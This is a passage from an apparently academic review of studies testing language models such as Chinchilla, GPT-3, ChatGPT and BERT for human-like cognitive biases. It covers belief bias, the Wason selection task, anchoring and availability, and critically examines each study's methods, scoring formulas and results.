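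*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments and compared the four standard selections. When the rule was abstract, like the one about D and 3, only 19 percent of these selections were p and not-q, and 39 percent were p and q. When the rule was deontic, meaning it concerned what people must or may do, 64 percent were p and not-q. For example, most people can see that enforcing a minimum drinking age means checking what the teenager is drinking and how old the beer drinker is.

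### What Chinchilla got wrong

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) gave both tasks to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They wrote new problems because the published ones might have been in its training data.

Dasgupta and colleagues began with an easier task, completing sentences such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are". The logical completion is "bigger than seas", which is false of real puddles. Chinchilla did better than chance when the logical completion was also true in reality, but not when it was false or when the sentence was about invented things such as vuffs and feps. They also measured the probability Chinchilla assigned to each conclusion without the rest of the problem. The more probable the correct conclusion was by itself, compared with the incorrect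 one, the more often Chinchilla chose it.

To test belief bias, the researchers wrote twelve sets of four arguments. The arguments in each set used the same three terms, such as flowers, reptiles and animals, and covered the four combinations of valid or invalid logic and believable or unbelievable conclusions. Like the people in the 1983 experiment, Chinchilla called about 90 percent of the arguments with believable conclusions valid, whether they were or not. Validity affected its answers less than believability did. But when it had to pick the valid conclusion from all the possible ones, it was right 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing, and believability hardly mattered. So Chinchilla could do some of the logic, and the bias depended partly on how the researchers asked the question.

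In the selection task, Chinchilla had to choose two of four cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. It did about that well on rules made of nonsense words and on arbitrary rules, such as "if the cards have a French word then they must have a positive number". It did much better on realistic rules, such as one requiring passengers who leave the United States to show a passport. Even on these rules, Thorstad reports in *Cognitive bias in large language models*, its best accuracy was about 50 percent.

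The most revealing errors came from realistic rules that Dasgupta and colleagues had altered. One required skydivers to have a wetsuit, and the cards showed skydiving, mountain biking, a parachute and a wetsuit. The correct choice is skydiving and the parachute, because a skydiver with a parachute instead of a wetsuit breaks the rule. On such rules, Chinchilla usually picked the right activity but often the wrong equipment. Here that would be the wetsuit, which is the right choice under the normal rule that skydivers need a parachute, so Chinchilla seems to have answered the familiar question instead of the one in the prompt. People often choose the cards named in an abstract rule (the p and q cards), which here are also skydiving and the wetsuit, but Chinchilla showed no such clear preference on arbitrary rules.

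An expanded version of the study, with Lampinen as first author, appeared in a journal in 2024. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Balappanawar and colleagues found similar effects across various rules of propositional logic, the logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not".

### Worked examples and newer models

Dasgupta and colleagues put up to five solved problems in the prompt, ahead of the one Chinchilla had to answer. They gave no rewards and did not change the model's parameters. Thorstad writes that they put Chinchilla through "five rounds of pretraining" that rewarded logical answers, after which its performance shifted substantially towards logic. The original study calls its method "few-shot training", which may explain the misunderstanding.

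The distinction matters because Thorstad uses the improvement to argue that Chinchilla could quickly learn to treat these tasks as logical ones, and that it had not been doing so. The sentence-completion results support the first claim. Five nonsense examples brought Chinchilla close to a perfect score, even on sentences about tiny seas. Since its parameters stayed the same, it must already have had the ability. The examples helped less with syllogisms, where a substantial belief bias remained. In the selection task they reduced errors mainly on realistic rules, and accuracy on arbitrary and nonsense rules stayed low whichever examples the researchers used. An improvement also doesn't show that Chinchilla had previously been reasoning well about probabilities, since it may not have known what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

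Newer models are much better at the selection task, but many still show the effect. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 80 problems with deontic rules, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and 80 with arbitrary rules about letters, numbers and the like. An answer counted as correct only if it named both of the right cards and no others. Without worked examples, some of the models scored as follows:

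| Model | Deontic rules | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B (reasoning) | 98% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 68% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 53% |

These open-weight models date from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest current systems may have a smaller gap or none. On the arbitrary rules, gpt-oss-120b turned both of the right cards at least 95 percent of the time, and most of its errors came from turning extra cards. People usually make the opposite mistake and leave out the not-q card. A gap between realistic and arbitrary rules is therefore not enough to show that a model reasons as people do.

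### When turning the q card is informative

People who choose the p and q cards may be giving a good answer to a different question, namely which cards they can expect to learn the most from. The psychologists Oaksford and Chater (1994) analyze the task this way in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, treating each card as an experiment.

Their everyday example is the claim that eating tripe makes people feel sick. An investigator could question someone who has eaten tripe (p), someone who hasn't (not-p), someone who feels sick (q) or someone who feels well (not-q). The investigator wants to choose between two hypotheses. According to the dependence hypothesis, everyone who eats tripe feels sick. According to the independence hypothesis, tripe makes no difference:

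$$\text{dependence: } P(q \mid p) = 1 \qquad \text{independence: } P(q \mid p) = P(q \mid \text{not-}p)$$

Oaksford and Chater measure the investigator's uncertainty by Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i P(h_i)\log_2 P(h_i)$$

The entropy is 1 bit when the two hypotheses are equally probable and 0 when one is certain. The value of a question is how much the investigator can expect the answer to reduce the entropy.

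They also assume that people treat both p and q as uncommon (the rarity assumption). Suppose that one person in 20 eats tripe, that one in ten of the others feels sick, and that the investigator initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely. In a town of 1,000 people, the dependence hypothesis predicts 145 sick people, all 50 tripe eaters and 95 others, so about 34 percent of the sick would have eaten tripe. The independence hypothesis predicts 100 sick people, of whom only 5 percent would have eaten it. Asking a sick person about tripe is therefore a fairly good test. Asking a healthy person is a poor one, because the hypotheses predict that 0 and 5 percent of healthy people, respectively, have eaten tripe, so the answer will nearly always be "no".

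The expected gain from asking the sick person follows from these figures. The chance of hearing "yes" is the average of 34 and 5 percent, or about 0.197. A "yes" would raise the probability of dependence from 50 to 87 percent and leave 0.548 bits of uncertainty. A "no" would lower it to 41 percent and leave 0.976 bits. The expected gain is

$$1 - (0.197 \times 0.548 + 0.803 \times 0.976) \approx 0.11 \text{ bits}$$

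The middle column below shows the results of the same calculation for all four people. The last column shows the results if half the town eats tripe and half of the others feel sick.

| Person questioned | Gain if p and q are rare (bits) | Gain if p and q are common (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ate tripe (p) | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Feels sick (q) | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Feels well (not-q) | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Ate no tripe (not-p) | 0 | 0 |

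When eating tripe and getting sick are both rare, the best two people to question are the one who ate tripe (p) and the one who is sick (q). When both are common, the best two are the one who ate tripe and the one who is not sick (not-q), which is the answer Wason considered correct. The choice of cards is a knowledge effect because it depends on how common someone believes p and q to be.

Oaksford and Chater argue that rarity is a sensible default assumption because most words pick out a small part of the world. In the 34 abstract versions of the task they collected, 845 participants turned the p card 89 percent of the time, the q card 62 percent, the not-q card 25 percent and the not-p card 16 percent. This order matches the middle column of the table.

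Deontic rules pose a different problem because someone enforcing one, such as a drinking age, already knows the rule and wants to catch people breaking it. Only the p and not-q cards can reveal a violation. On this account, people may be right to choose different cards for the two kinds of rule, even though both have the form "if p, then q".

Belief bias has a related defence. Classical logic allows the inference from "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety can fly" to "if Tweety is a bird and is one second old, Tweety can fly". People who reject the conclusion are using what they know about newly hatched birds, and they seem to be right. If a good inference is one that makes its conclusion probable, then the conclusion's prior probability matters. On Thorstad's surrogate account, both defences would also apply to language models.

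### Objections to the probabilistic reading

The probabilistic reading assumes that people want to learn about a general relationship. But experimenters often ask only whether the rule holds for the four cards on the table, and then the q card is useless, because nothing on its back could break the rule. The tripe investigator can learn from a sick person only because that person was sampled from a larger population. People may carry over a habit from such cases to the card task, where it doesn't apply, which would explain the error without justifying it.

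Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic about which cards to turn. Oaksford and Chater answered him in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996). More recently, Vindrola and Crupi defended Wason's answer in *Bayesians Too Should Follow Wason* (2024), using a framework in which inquiry aims to make beliefs more accurate.

Evans and Over (1996), in *Rationality in the Selection Task*, objected to using the reduction in entropy to measure a card's value. One problem is that good evidence can increase uncertainty. Someone whose confidence in a hypothesis falls from 90 to 50 percent after seeing new evidence has learned something important, but their entropy has risen from 0.47 bits to 1. Oaksford and Chater replied that an equivalent measure avoids the problem and gives the same results.

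It is also unclear whether people choose cards in the way the theory describes. Ragni and colleagues found that people's choices of the four cards depend on one another, and they set aside Oaksford and Chater's theory because it doesn't predict how often people choose each combination of cards. They preferred an older theory, in which people differ in how well they understand that a rule can be shown to be false. In the abstract of *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), critics replied that this older theory often fails to fit the data and that the data cannot determine the values of its parameters. Oaksford and Chater maintain in *Optimal data selection* that some version of their model still gives the best account.

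Even if it does, their claim is weaker than a full defence of people's reasoning. They distinguish behaviour that suits an environment from reasoning that follows the rules of logic or probability, and in their 1994 article they claim only that people's behaviour in the selection task suits an environment. A critic can accept that choosing p and q is a useful habit and still call it a mistake when the instructions require something else.

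Thorstad extends the defence to Chinchilla. He reports that it often turned the q card, as the probabilistic account predicts, and concludes that its choices fit this account better than the logical one. But Dasgupta and colleagues found that, in most conditions, Chinchilla wrongly turned the not-p card about as often as the q card. The not-p card has an expected gain of zero, so neither account gives a reason to turn it. Some of Chinchilla's errors may be good answers to a different question, but many look like ordinary failures to solve the problem.

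### What a test of availability or anchoring also needs

Despite this disagreement about what the errors mean, the patterns were easy to produce. Dasgupta and colleagues could replace reptiles with nonsense words and know that the arguments would still be valid. They also did not have to give Chinchilla the relevant knowledge, because a model trained on a vast amount of text has already learned that seas are larger than puddles. They had another language model write the true comparisons for the sentence-completion task and only filtered them by hand.

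Tests of availability and anchoring have to meet several further conditions.

**Anchoring requires the model to be uncertain of the answer.** An anchor can have little effect on an estimate of Everest's height if the model remembers the exact figure. People in the wheel-of-fortune experiment had to guess what percentage of United Nations members were African countries, but a model may have read the list of members many times. Syllogisms avoid this problem because nobody can judge whether an argument about reptiles is valid just by knowing about reptiles.

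An input's effect on a model counts as a bias only if the input is irrelevant or the model gives it too much weight. In a syllogism, the truth of the conclusion is irrelevant to whether it follows from the premises, but no comparable rule determines whether a number in a prompt is relevant. People seldom include numbers in their questions for no reason, so a model that treats an unexplained number as a hint will often be right, and the researcher has to work out how much weight the number deserves.

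**Tests of availability and anchoring require something in the model that corresponds to recall or adjustment.** Belief bias is defined by its effect on judgments, so a test of it can ignore how the judgments were made. Availability is a claim about memory. When the whole list of famous names is in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall them, so a wrong answer may be only a counting error. Adjustment is also a process, and estimates alone seldom show whether it occurred.

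The test material must be new to the model, because a model may recognise a famous experiment and repeat the published answer. Researchers can generate new syllogisms almost without limit, but a new availability test needs items that differ in how easily the model retrieves them, and researchers must identify those items.

Measuring a bias requires an agreed correct response. When a model estimates a mountain's height after seeing an anchor, the correct response is the most reasonable estimate given the information the model had, not the mountain's true height. A test of logical validity at least has a definite answer to score against, even if people disagree about whether logic is the right standard.

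Knowledge effects are therefore easy to reproduce in a model but hard to call errors, because whether they are errors depends on whether people should reason by logic or by probability. Thorstad turns to availability and anchoring because he hopes to find less controversial cases there. Few people would defend an estimate of African membership of the United Nations that depends on the spin of a wheel, so the same mistake in a model, under suitable conditions, would be much harder to excuse than turning over the wrong card.

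## Classic questions and test batteries put to language models

The most direct way to look for anchoring in a language model is to ask it the questions that psychologists have asked people. Researchers began with these questions and then moved on to large batteries that cover many biases at once. Anchoring effects appear in most of these tests, and availability effects in fewer. It is harder to tell whether the effects are errors, because the tests often give a model some reason to change its answer.

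### Anchors stated as facts

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, gave Jacowitz and Kahneman's estimation questions to OpenAI's GPT-3, as a side study to their work on models that write code. They left out one of the 15 questions, about the number of bars in Berkeley, which has no clear answer. Jacowitz and Kahneman had taken their anchors from other people's guesses, but Jones and Steinhardt set theirs 20 or 50 percent above or below the true answer. For the Mississippi, whose length they gave as 2,350 miles, the 50 percent anchors were 1,175 and 3,525 miles. GPT-3 answered each question once without an anchor and again after a sentence stating, for example, that the river is longer than 1,175 miles.

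With a high and a low anchor for each question, there were 28 anchored prompts at each distance:

| Change in GPT-3's answer | Anchors 20% from the truth | Anchors 50% from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the anchor | 8 (28.6%) | 12 (42.9%) |
| Away from the anchor | 3 (10.7%) | 3 (10.7%) |
| No change | 3 (10.7%) | 4 (14.3%) |
| Unusable answer | 14 (50.0%) | 9 (32.1%) |

On average, 41 percent of the answers were gibberish. Of the 33 usable ones, 20 moved towards the anchor and six moved away from it.

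The wording of the anchors is a bigger problem than the small sample. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, people had to decide whether the percentage was above or below the number on the wheel. GPT-3's prompt instead stated that the river is longer than 1,175 miles, which is true. If GPT-3 would otherwise have answered 800, it could only be right by moving towards the anchor. An anchor within 20 percent of the truth is also more accurate than many guesses, so it deserves a lot of weight.

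Not every move towards the anchor is justified in this way. Suppose a model considers 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 miles equally likely lengths for a river, so its best estimate is 2,000. Learning that the river is longer than 1,175 miles rules out the lowest value and raises the average of the others to 2,500, which is further from the anchor. But people who say that a river is longer than some figure usually pick one fairly close to the truth, so a model that has learned this pattern from text has a reason to move closer. Jones and Steinhardt sorted the answers only by direction, which mixes necessary corrections with mistakes.

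GPT-3's one clear mistake was to repeat the anchor exactly in 67 percent of its updated estimates, even though a river longer than 1,175 miles cannot be 1,175 miles long. This looks more like copying a number from the prompt than adjusting away from it, although other answers fell between the anchor and the original estimate, as people's often do.

Some of the anchors were strange. Adding 50 percent to the year the telephone was invented gives 2814, a bound that is true but uninformative. Jones and Steinhardt also used 656 gallons, which looks like an annual figure, as the average American's monthly petrol consumption. If it is annual, the statement that people use more than 328 gallons a month was false.

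### A bartender's books and a broken phone

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, wrote new questions and put them to both people and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. To test anchoring, they asked for a random number between 10 and 20, then whether John, a bartender living in Memphis, has more or fewer books than that number, and finally exactly how many he has. In the other condition, the range was 100 to 200. They chose details about John that would reveal as little as possible about how many books he has. When they tried Boston instead of Memphis, ChatGPT's response mentioned the city's many universities.

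ChatGPT's estimates averaged 21 books after a low number and 106 after a high one, over 30 separate conversations in each condition. The averages for 60 people were 22.5 and 80.5. If the random numbers averaged 15 and 150, the anchoring indices for ChatGPT and for people were

$$\frac{106 - 21}{150 - 15} \approx 0.63 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{80.5 - 22.5}{150 - 15} \approx 0.43$$

Ten further conversations with GPT-4 gave similar averages, 22 and 94.

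This is a better test than the one with GPT-3, because nobody claimed that the number had anything to do with John. But the numbers were random only within ranges the researchers had picked, and someone asked to compare John's books with a number between 100 and 200 may suspect that numbers of this size are plausible. Neither ChatGPT nor the participants knew anything else about his shelves, so it was reasonable to give even a weak hint some weight. Later experiments deal with this by stating explicitly that the number is irrelevant.

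The availability question involved a choice between two phones, A and B. Phone B was cheaper and experts rated it slightly higher, but the boss's brother had bought one and it had broken within a week. ChatGPT chose phone A in all 20 trials, and 14 of 20 people did the same. ChatGPT usually justified its choice by saying that phone B was riskier and less reliable.

One broken phone is weak evidence against the experts' ratings, so ChatGPT and most of the participants probably gave the story too much weight. It is less clear that the availability heuristic was the reason. Tversky and Kahneman's heuristic relies on examples that come to mind, and here the example was in the question, next to the better evidence. The task is a useful test of how a model weighs a vivid story against dull facts, but it doesn't depend on memory.

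Suri and colleagues were mainly interested in what ChatGPT could reveal about people. Psychologists often explain heuristics by people's wish to save mental effort, which Suri and colleagues assume a language model doesn't have. They reason that if a model trained to predict words shows the same effects, patterns in language may cause some of them in people too. They also allow that the causes may differ between people and the model. Their data can't show which is true, because the study compared only people's and ChatGPT's answers and the justifications they gave afterwards.

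### Models that know the answer

*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2023) mentions an attempt to repeat 14 psychological studies with GPT-3. In six of them, GPT-3's answers hardly varied between conditions because it favoured one answer so strongly.

To test anchoring, Shaki and colleagues therefore looked for a quantity that GPT-3 could not have memorised. They generated random strings of 40 to 60 symbols and asked a later version of GPT-3 to complete a line of computer code with the length of the string. It could only estimate the length of strings this long. The anchors, which appeared earlier in the code, were either small (10 to 29) or large (71 to 90). Each version of the test had 840 prompts, and GPT-3's average estimates were:

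| What came before the string | Small anchors | Large anchors |
|---|---|---|
| A variable set to one number | 41.5 | 41.3 |
| Two variables set to two numbers | 41.1 | 39.9 |
| Another string with its correct length | 45.8 | 42.0 |
| Two other strings with their correct lengths | 48.9 | 46.3 |

Anchoring would make the estimates in the right-hand column larger. They are smaller in every row, although the difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. Shaki and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 does not show the anchoring effect.

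That conclusion is too broad. A number that a program stores in a variable and never uses is an incidental anchor, since nothing in the task requires comparing it with the length of the string. The human evidence is weakest for incidental anchors, so GPT-3 may have behaved here much as people would. The other strings in the last two versions were worked examples, which may show a model how to do the task as well as supplying a number. Shaki and colleagues also recorded only GPT-3's most probable answer, so they would have missed a small shift in the probabilities of other answers.

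An invented quantity, such as the annual exports of a fictional country, would also prevent a model from remembering the answer. But the anchor would then be the only relevant number the model had, so *w\**, the best weight on an anchor, would be close to 1, and repeating the anchor would not be an error. For a fact the model knows well, *w\** is close to 0 and the model should ignore the anchor. A useful test needs quantities between these extremes, and the researcher has to measure the model's uncertainty before introducing the anchor.

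### Models that know the experiment

Suri and colleagues first planned to use the classic questions, including Tversky and Kahneman's problem about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. ChatGPT consistently made the same mistake. Gaurav Suri wrote about this on social media, and the next day ChatGPT got the problem right. The researchers suspected OpenAI had corrected it through training on human feedback, but they had no way to check.

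A famous problem is hard to use as a test. A model may give the right answer because it has read an explanation of the puzzle, or the wrong one because it has read the answer participants usually give. Neither answer would reveal much about how it handles an unfamiliar problem of the same kind.

A researcher can separate these possibilities by, for example, adapting Solomon Asch's conformity experiments from the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors had all named the same wrong line. The answer was obvious, but participants agreed with the actors about a third of the time. A researcher can write this up as a transcript in which other speakers answer first, then vary whether the prompt names Asch's experiment or presents the task as a routine exercise. The researcher can also vary whether the prompt uses the original lines or new material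 with the same structure, such as matching strings of invented symbols.

A model that follows the group only when the prompt names the experiment may be treating the name as an instruction to reproduce the famous result, which is different from being easily swayed by a group. If it follows the group when judging lines but not symbols, it is probably reproducing the original study from its training data, provided that the two tasks are equally hard for it. Conformity on new material in an unnamed experiment is the best evidence that a group can sway the model, although the model might still recognise the experiment from its structure.

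The tests by Jones and Steinhardt and by Suri and colleagues did not vary these two things. The bartender question used new material and did not mention anchoring, so it falls under the most informative of the four combinations. But it has the same structure as nearly every textbook example of anchoring: a number, a question about whether the answer is more or less than that number, and then an estimate.

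### Thirty biases in one battery

Language models can also produce new test material in bulk. Malberg and colleagues wrote a template for each of the 30 biases they tested and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fill in the gaps to suit 200 management scenarios. With five variations per scenario, this gave 1,000 tests of each bias. Every test has a control version and a treatment version that differs only in the part meant to cause the bias. The researchers checked 300 tests by hand and found flaws in three.

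In one of the anchoring tests, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company deciding what share of a budget to spend promoting a new package. It chooses from eleven options between 0 and 100 percent. In the treatment version, the model is first asked whether it intends to allocate more than 87 percent, a number generated by a program.

Malberg and colleagues score all 30 biases with one formula. If the model answers $a_1$ in the control version and $a_2$ in the treatment version, the score is

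$$m = k \, \frac{|a_1 - y_1| - |a_2 - y_2|}{\max\left(|a_1 - y_1|,\ |a_2 - y_2|\right)}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are reference values and *k* is either 1 or −1, depending on the order of the options. With the anchor of 87 as the reference value for both answers, a manager who moved from 40 to 60 percent would cut the distance to the anchor from 47 points to 27 and score 20/47, or about 0.43. In most tests of other biases the reference values are zero, and the score is the difference between the answers divided by the larger one.

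The average anchoring score across 20 models was 0.39, the fifth highest of the 30 biases. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had the highest score (0.67), and GPT-4o scored 0.60. Only WizardLM-2 7B scored slightly below zero. A baseline that chose options at random averaged 0.00, so the scoring formula doesn't produce the effect.

Availability was much weaker. It came seventeenth, with an average below 0.24, and GPT-4o scored 0.13.

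The anchoring scores show that models' answers shift, but not how far they should shift, because there is no correct budget for promoting an unspecified package. The model also had no way to know that the number 87 was arbitrary. A manager whose director asks, "Do you intend to spend more than 87 percent on this?" learns that the director finds such a figure conceivable, and may sensibly raise the budget a little. This reasoning might justify a shift from 40 to 50 percent, but a shift to 85 would be hard to defend.

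The availability test has a similar weakness. The treatment version supplies a recent example of an outcome, and any rise in the model's estimate of that outcome's probability counts as bias. But an example can be evidence. Suppose a manager doesn't know whether a supplier is a good one, which delivers late 10 percent of the time, or a bad one, which delivers late 30 percent of the time. If the two are equally likely, the probability that the next delivery will be late is 20 percent. Then a delivery arrives late. The probability that the supplier is a bad one rises to

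$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.75$$

and the probability that the next delivery will be late rises to

$$0.75 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.25$$

The manager should therefore raise the estimate from 20 to 25 percent, and a test that counts any rise as bias would mark this correct revision as an error. How much an example should matter depends on what the manager already knew. If the company had records of a thousand deliveries, one more late delivery should hardly change the estimate, and a jump of ten points would be a clear error. A test of availability would have to specify this background, or at least compare a recent example with an older one that is equally informative.

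The formula also magnifies small changes at the low end of the scale, where estimates of rare events belong. If the answers are entered as percentages and the reference values are zero, a rise from 10 to 20 percent scores 0.50, while a rise from 80 to 90 percent scores 0.11. So a model that always shifted its answers by ten points would look far more biased about rare events than about common ones.

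Malberg and colleagues also compare models by their average absolute scores, which ignore the direction of each shift. The 20 models averaged 0.36, and the random baseline scored 0.54. Random choices show no cognitive bias, but the two answers often differ, and the absolute score counts every difference. A low absolute score may therefore reflect consistency rather than a lack of bias.

### A larger battery without a control

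Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates for eight biases, then collected about 2.8 million responses from 45 models. They report behaviour consistent with bias in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases. These figures are averages over all eight biases for the best and the worst model, OpenAI's o4-mini and a very small version of Qwen2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. They say little about availability or anchoring, for which the results were quite different from each other:

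| Model | Anchoring: answers consistent with bias | Availability: answers consistent with bias |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 28% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44% | 51% |

Larger models did much better on availability. An example from Knipper and colleagues suggests why. A traveller remembers a friend's story about a turbulent flight that ended in an emergency landing, and asks whether flying or driving is safer. "Driving" counts as the biased answer. But it is well known that flying is safer, and the comparison is a stock example in popular accounts of availability. Google's Gemma 2 9B answered a similar question by explaining that stories about crashes are anecdotes and that flying is statistically one of the safest ways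 to travel. A large model may pass because it has learned this fact, and a vivid story might still bias its response to a question it couldn't answer from memory.

Their anchoring example is fairer in one respect, because the anchor is plainly a poor guide. The model is told that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstate highways last year, probably most of them tourists, and is then asked how many people live in Florida. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased, since the population is over 20 million. But this test too depends on knowledge, because a model that knows the population will pass, and one that doesn't may reasonably take the traffic figure as its best clue.

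Malberg and colleagues measured bias as a change from a control answer, while Knipper and colleagues decided in advance which answer was biased and counted how often each model gave it. A model that preferred driving for some other reason, or chose at random, would also look biased by this count. The smallest models gave the biased answer on availability questions about half the time, which may be closer to guessing than to a heuristic.

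The scoring can also make a weak model look good. Knipper and colleagues sorted answers into biased, unbiased and unrelated, and calculated the share of all answers that were biased, so unrelated answers lower a model's bias score. That may partly explain why the 1-billion-parameter Llama model did better on anchoring than the 8-billion-parameter model. To classify the answers, a program searched each response for text resembling the options and checked whether the words around it were positive or negative, which probably introduced some further errors.

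The battery presented each scenario at five levels of detail, from a bare question to one with added background and instructions. The share of biased answers on availability fell from 28 percent at the first level to 13 percent at the fourth, where the prompts often asked for objective and accurate answers. Anchoring barely changed, from 39 percent to 38 percent. Such instructions may help a model discount a story when it already has reason to, but they don't give it a better estimate to replace an anchor.

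### More time to think

If biases come from quick, intuitive judgments, as many psychologists believe, a model that reasons for longer before answering should be less biased. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' battery, five for each of six biases. Seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family answered the control and treatment versions ten times each. The reasoning models did so under several limits on thinking tokens, up to 8,192. The study made 12,350 calls to the models in all.

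Kraishan's score is the average shift between the two versions as a fraction of the whole scale, so a score of 1 would mean moving from one end to the other. A positive score means a shift in the direction that the bias predicts for people:

| Bias | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
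| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction, and it appeared in all seven models. The average shift was about 16 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and it remained statistically significant after a correction for testing six biases at once. Availability was absent; its average score was small, negative in six models and positive in the seventh. Framing was reliably reversed. Scores for the other three biases were negative in every model, but five scenarios each were too few to establish a reversal.

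Kraishan's standardised anchoring effect of *d* = 1.89 is not comparable with the 0.83 that Schley and Weingarten found for people. The human figure is the difference between two groups divided by how much individuals vary. Kraishan's is the average shift divided by how much the shift varied across 85 combinations of model, thinking limit and scenario, each averaged over ten answers per version. Averaging removes much of the random variation, so a moderate but very consistent shift gives a large *d*.

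Longer reasoning brought no reliable benefit. In each of the four families, the reasoning model's answers shifted slightly more, regardless of direction, than those of the comparison model without reasoning, but the overall difference could easily be due to chance. The shifts also did not become reliably smaller when a model used more tokens.

The second finding covers a narrower range of token use than the limits suggest. Kraishan recorded how many tokens the models used, and GPT-5.1 averaged about 117 whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model often exceeded the lowest limit, and their reasoning couldn't be turned off. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the limits as intended, but its average rose just from 437 tokens at the lowest limit to 620 at the highest. The study therefore shows that a few hundred extra tokens of thought don't remove anchoring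 in these models, which are older than the strongest current ones. It can't show what happens when a model works on a judgment for an hour.

Knipper and colleagues had similarly found that their reasoning models were less affected by framing than other models of the same size, without comparable gains on the other biases. It makes sense that anchoring didn't improve as much if the models treat the number as information, because someone who believes that an 87 percent budget is a serious suggestion won't stop believing it after thinking for longer.

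Kraishan also added an instruction to the anchoring scenarios telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchoring effect fell in all five scenarios, but only by an average of about 1.5 percentage points out of 16, so most of it remained. The reduction just missed statistical significance, and the effect grew in one model.

The reversals are puzzling because Malberg and colleagues found positive average scores for framing (0.41) and loss aversion (0.33) with tests from the same battery. Kraishan suggests that newer training methods may have pushed models past neutrality, and notes that the two studies sampled answers differently. The reversals may also come from the scoring formulas. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer and Kraishan does the opposite, but both then multiply by the benchmark's parameter *k*. If Kraishan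 used the same values of *k*, any test with reference values of zero would have the wrong sign, and the reversed framing effect would be an ordinary framing effect. Kraishan has released the code, so other researchers can check this.

Such a mistake would not affect the comparison of reasoning models with others, which ignores the direction of the shifts. The availability score would change from slightly below zero to slightly above it. The anchoring result is harder to assess because Kraishan's formula doesn't include the anchor. A positive score means a shift towards the anchor only if *k* reflects whether each anchor was higher or lower than the model's original answer.

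The finding of no availability bias is based on five scenarios, from a test that would have counted a reasonable response to evidence as bias. It suggests that these models don't greatly overreact to an example in a prompt. But a model can use an example in its prompt just as easily whether the example is common or rare in the world, so the result is weak evidence about whether models favour what appeared most often in their training data.

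## Tests that read availability from the frequency of training examples

The availability heuristic depends on memory, and a language model's closest equivalent to memory is what it learned from its training data. Two pairs of researchers therefore tested for availability bias by checking whether models favour answers that were common in training. One pair used medical sentences and knew how common each answer was, while the other used computer code and had to guess the frequencies.

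### Sorting drug interactions

Lin and Ng (2023), in *Mind the Biases*, tested BERT-base, a fairly small language model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. They fine-tuned it to sort sentences that mention two drugs into five classes: explanations of how one drug interferes with the other (mechanism), descriptions of the result (effect), recommendations about what to do (advice), bare statements that the drugs interact (int), and sentences that describe no interaction between them (negative). Negative sentences make up 85.2 percent of the data, effect 6.2, mechanism 4.9, advice 3.1 and int 0.6.

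The researchers put a blank in front of each sentence. BERT's answer was whichever of five words, such as "false", "effect" or "advice", had the highest probability of filling it.

To measure availability bias, they made 100 content-free prompts. They took 20 test sentences from each class and replaced every medical term with "N/A", so that one sentence described a drug that "competes with a N/A of N/A for N/A". Lin and Ng reason that an unbiased model could only guess at random, giving each class 20 percent of the answers. The availability score of a class is its distance from that figure:

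$$\text{score} = \left|\frac{\text{number of prompts given this label}}{100} - \frac{1}{5}\right|$$

A model that gave every prompt the same label would score 80 percent for that label, the maximum. The score doesn't show whether a class got more or less than 20 percent of the answers, but readers can work out each share because the five must add up to 100 percent. The last column is F1, which combines the share of interactions in ordinary test sentences that BERT found with the share of its findings that were right.

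| Training examples | Score for "negative" | Answers "negative" | Answers "effect" | F1 on interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.3 | 46.3% | 53.7% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 77.7 | 97.7% | 0% | 12.4% |
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 59.7% | 3.7% | 56.2% |
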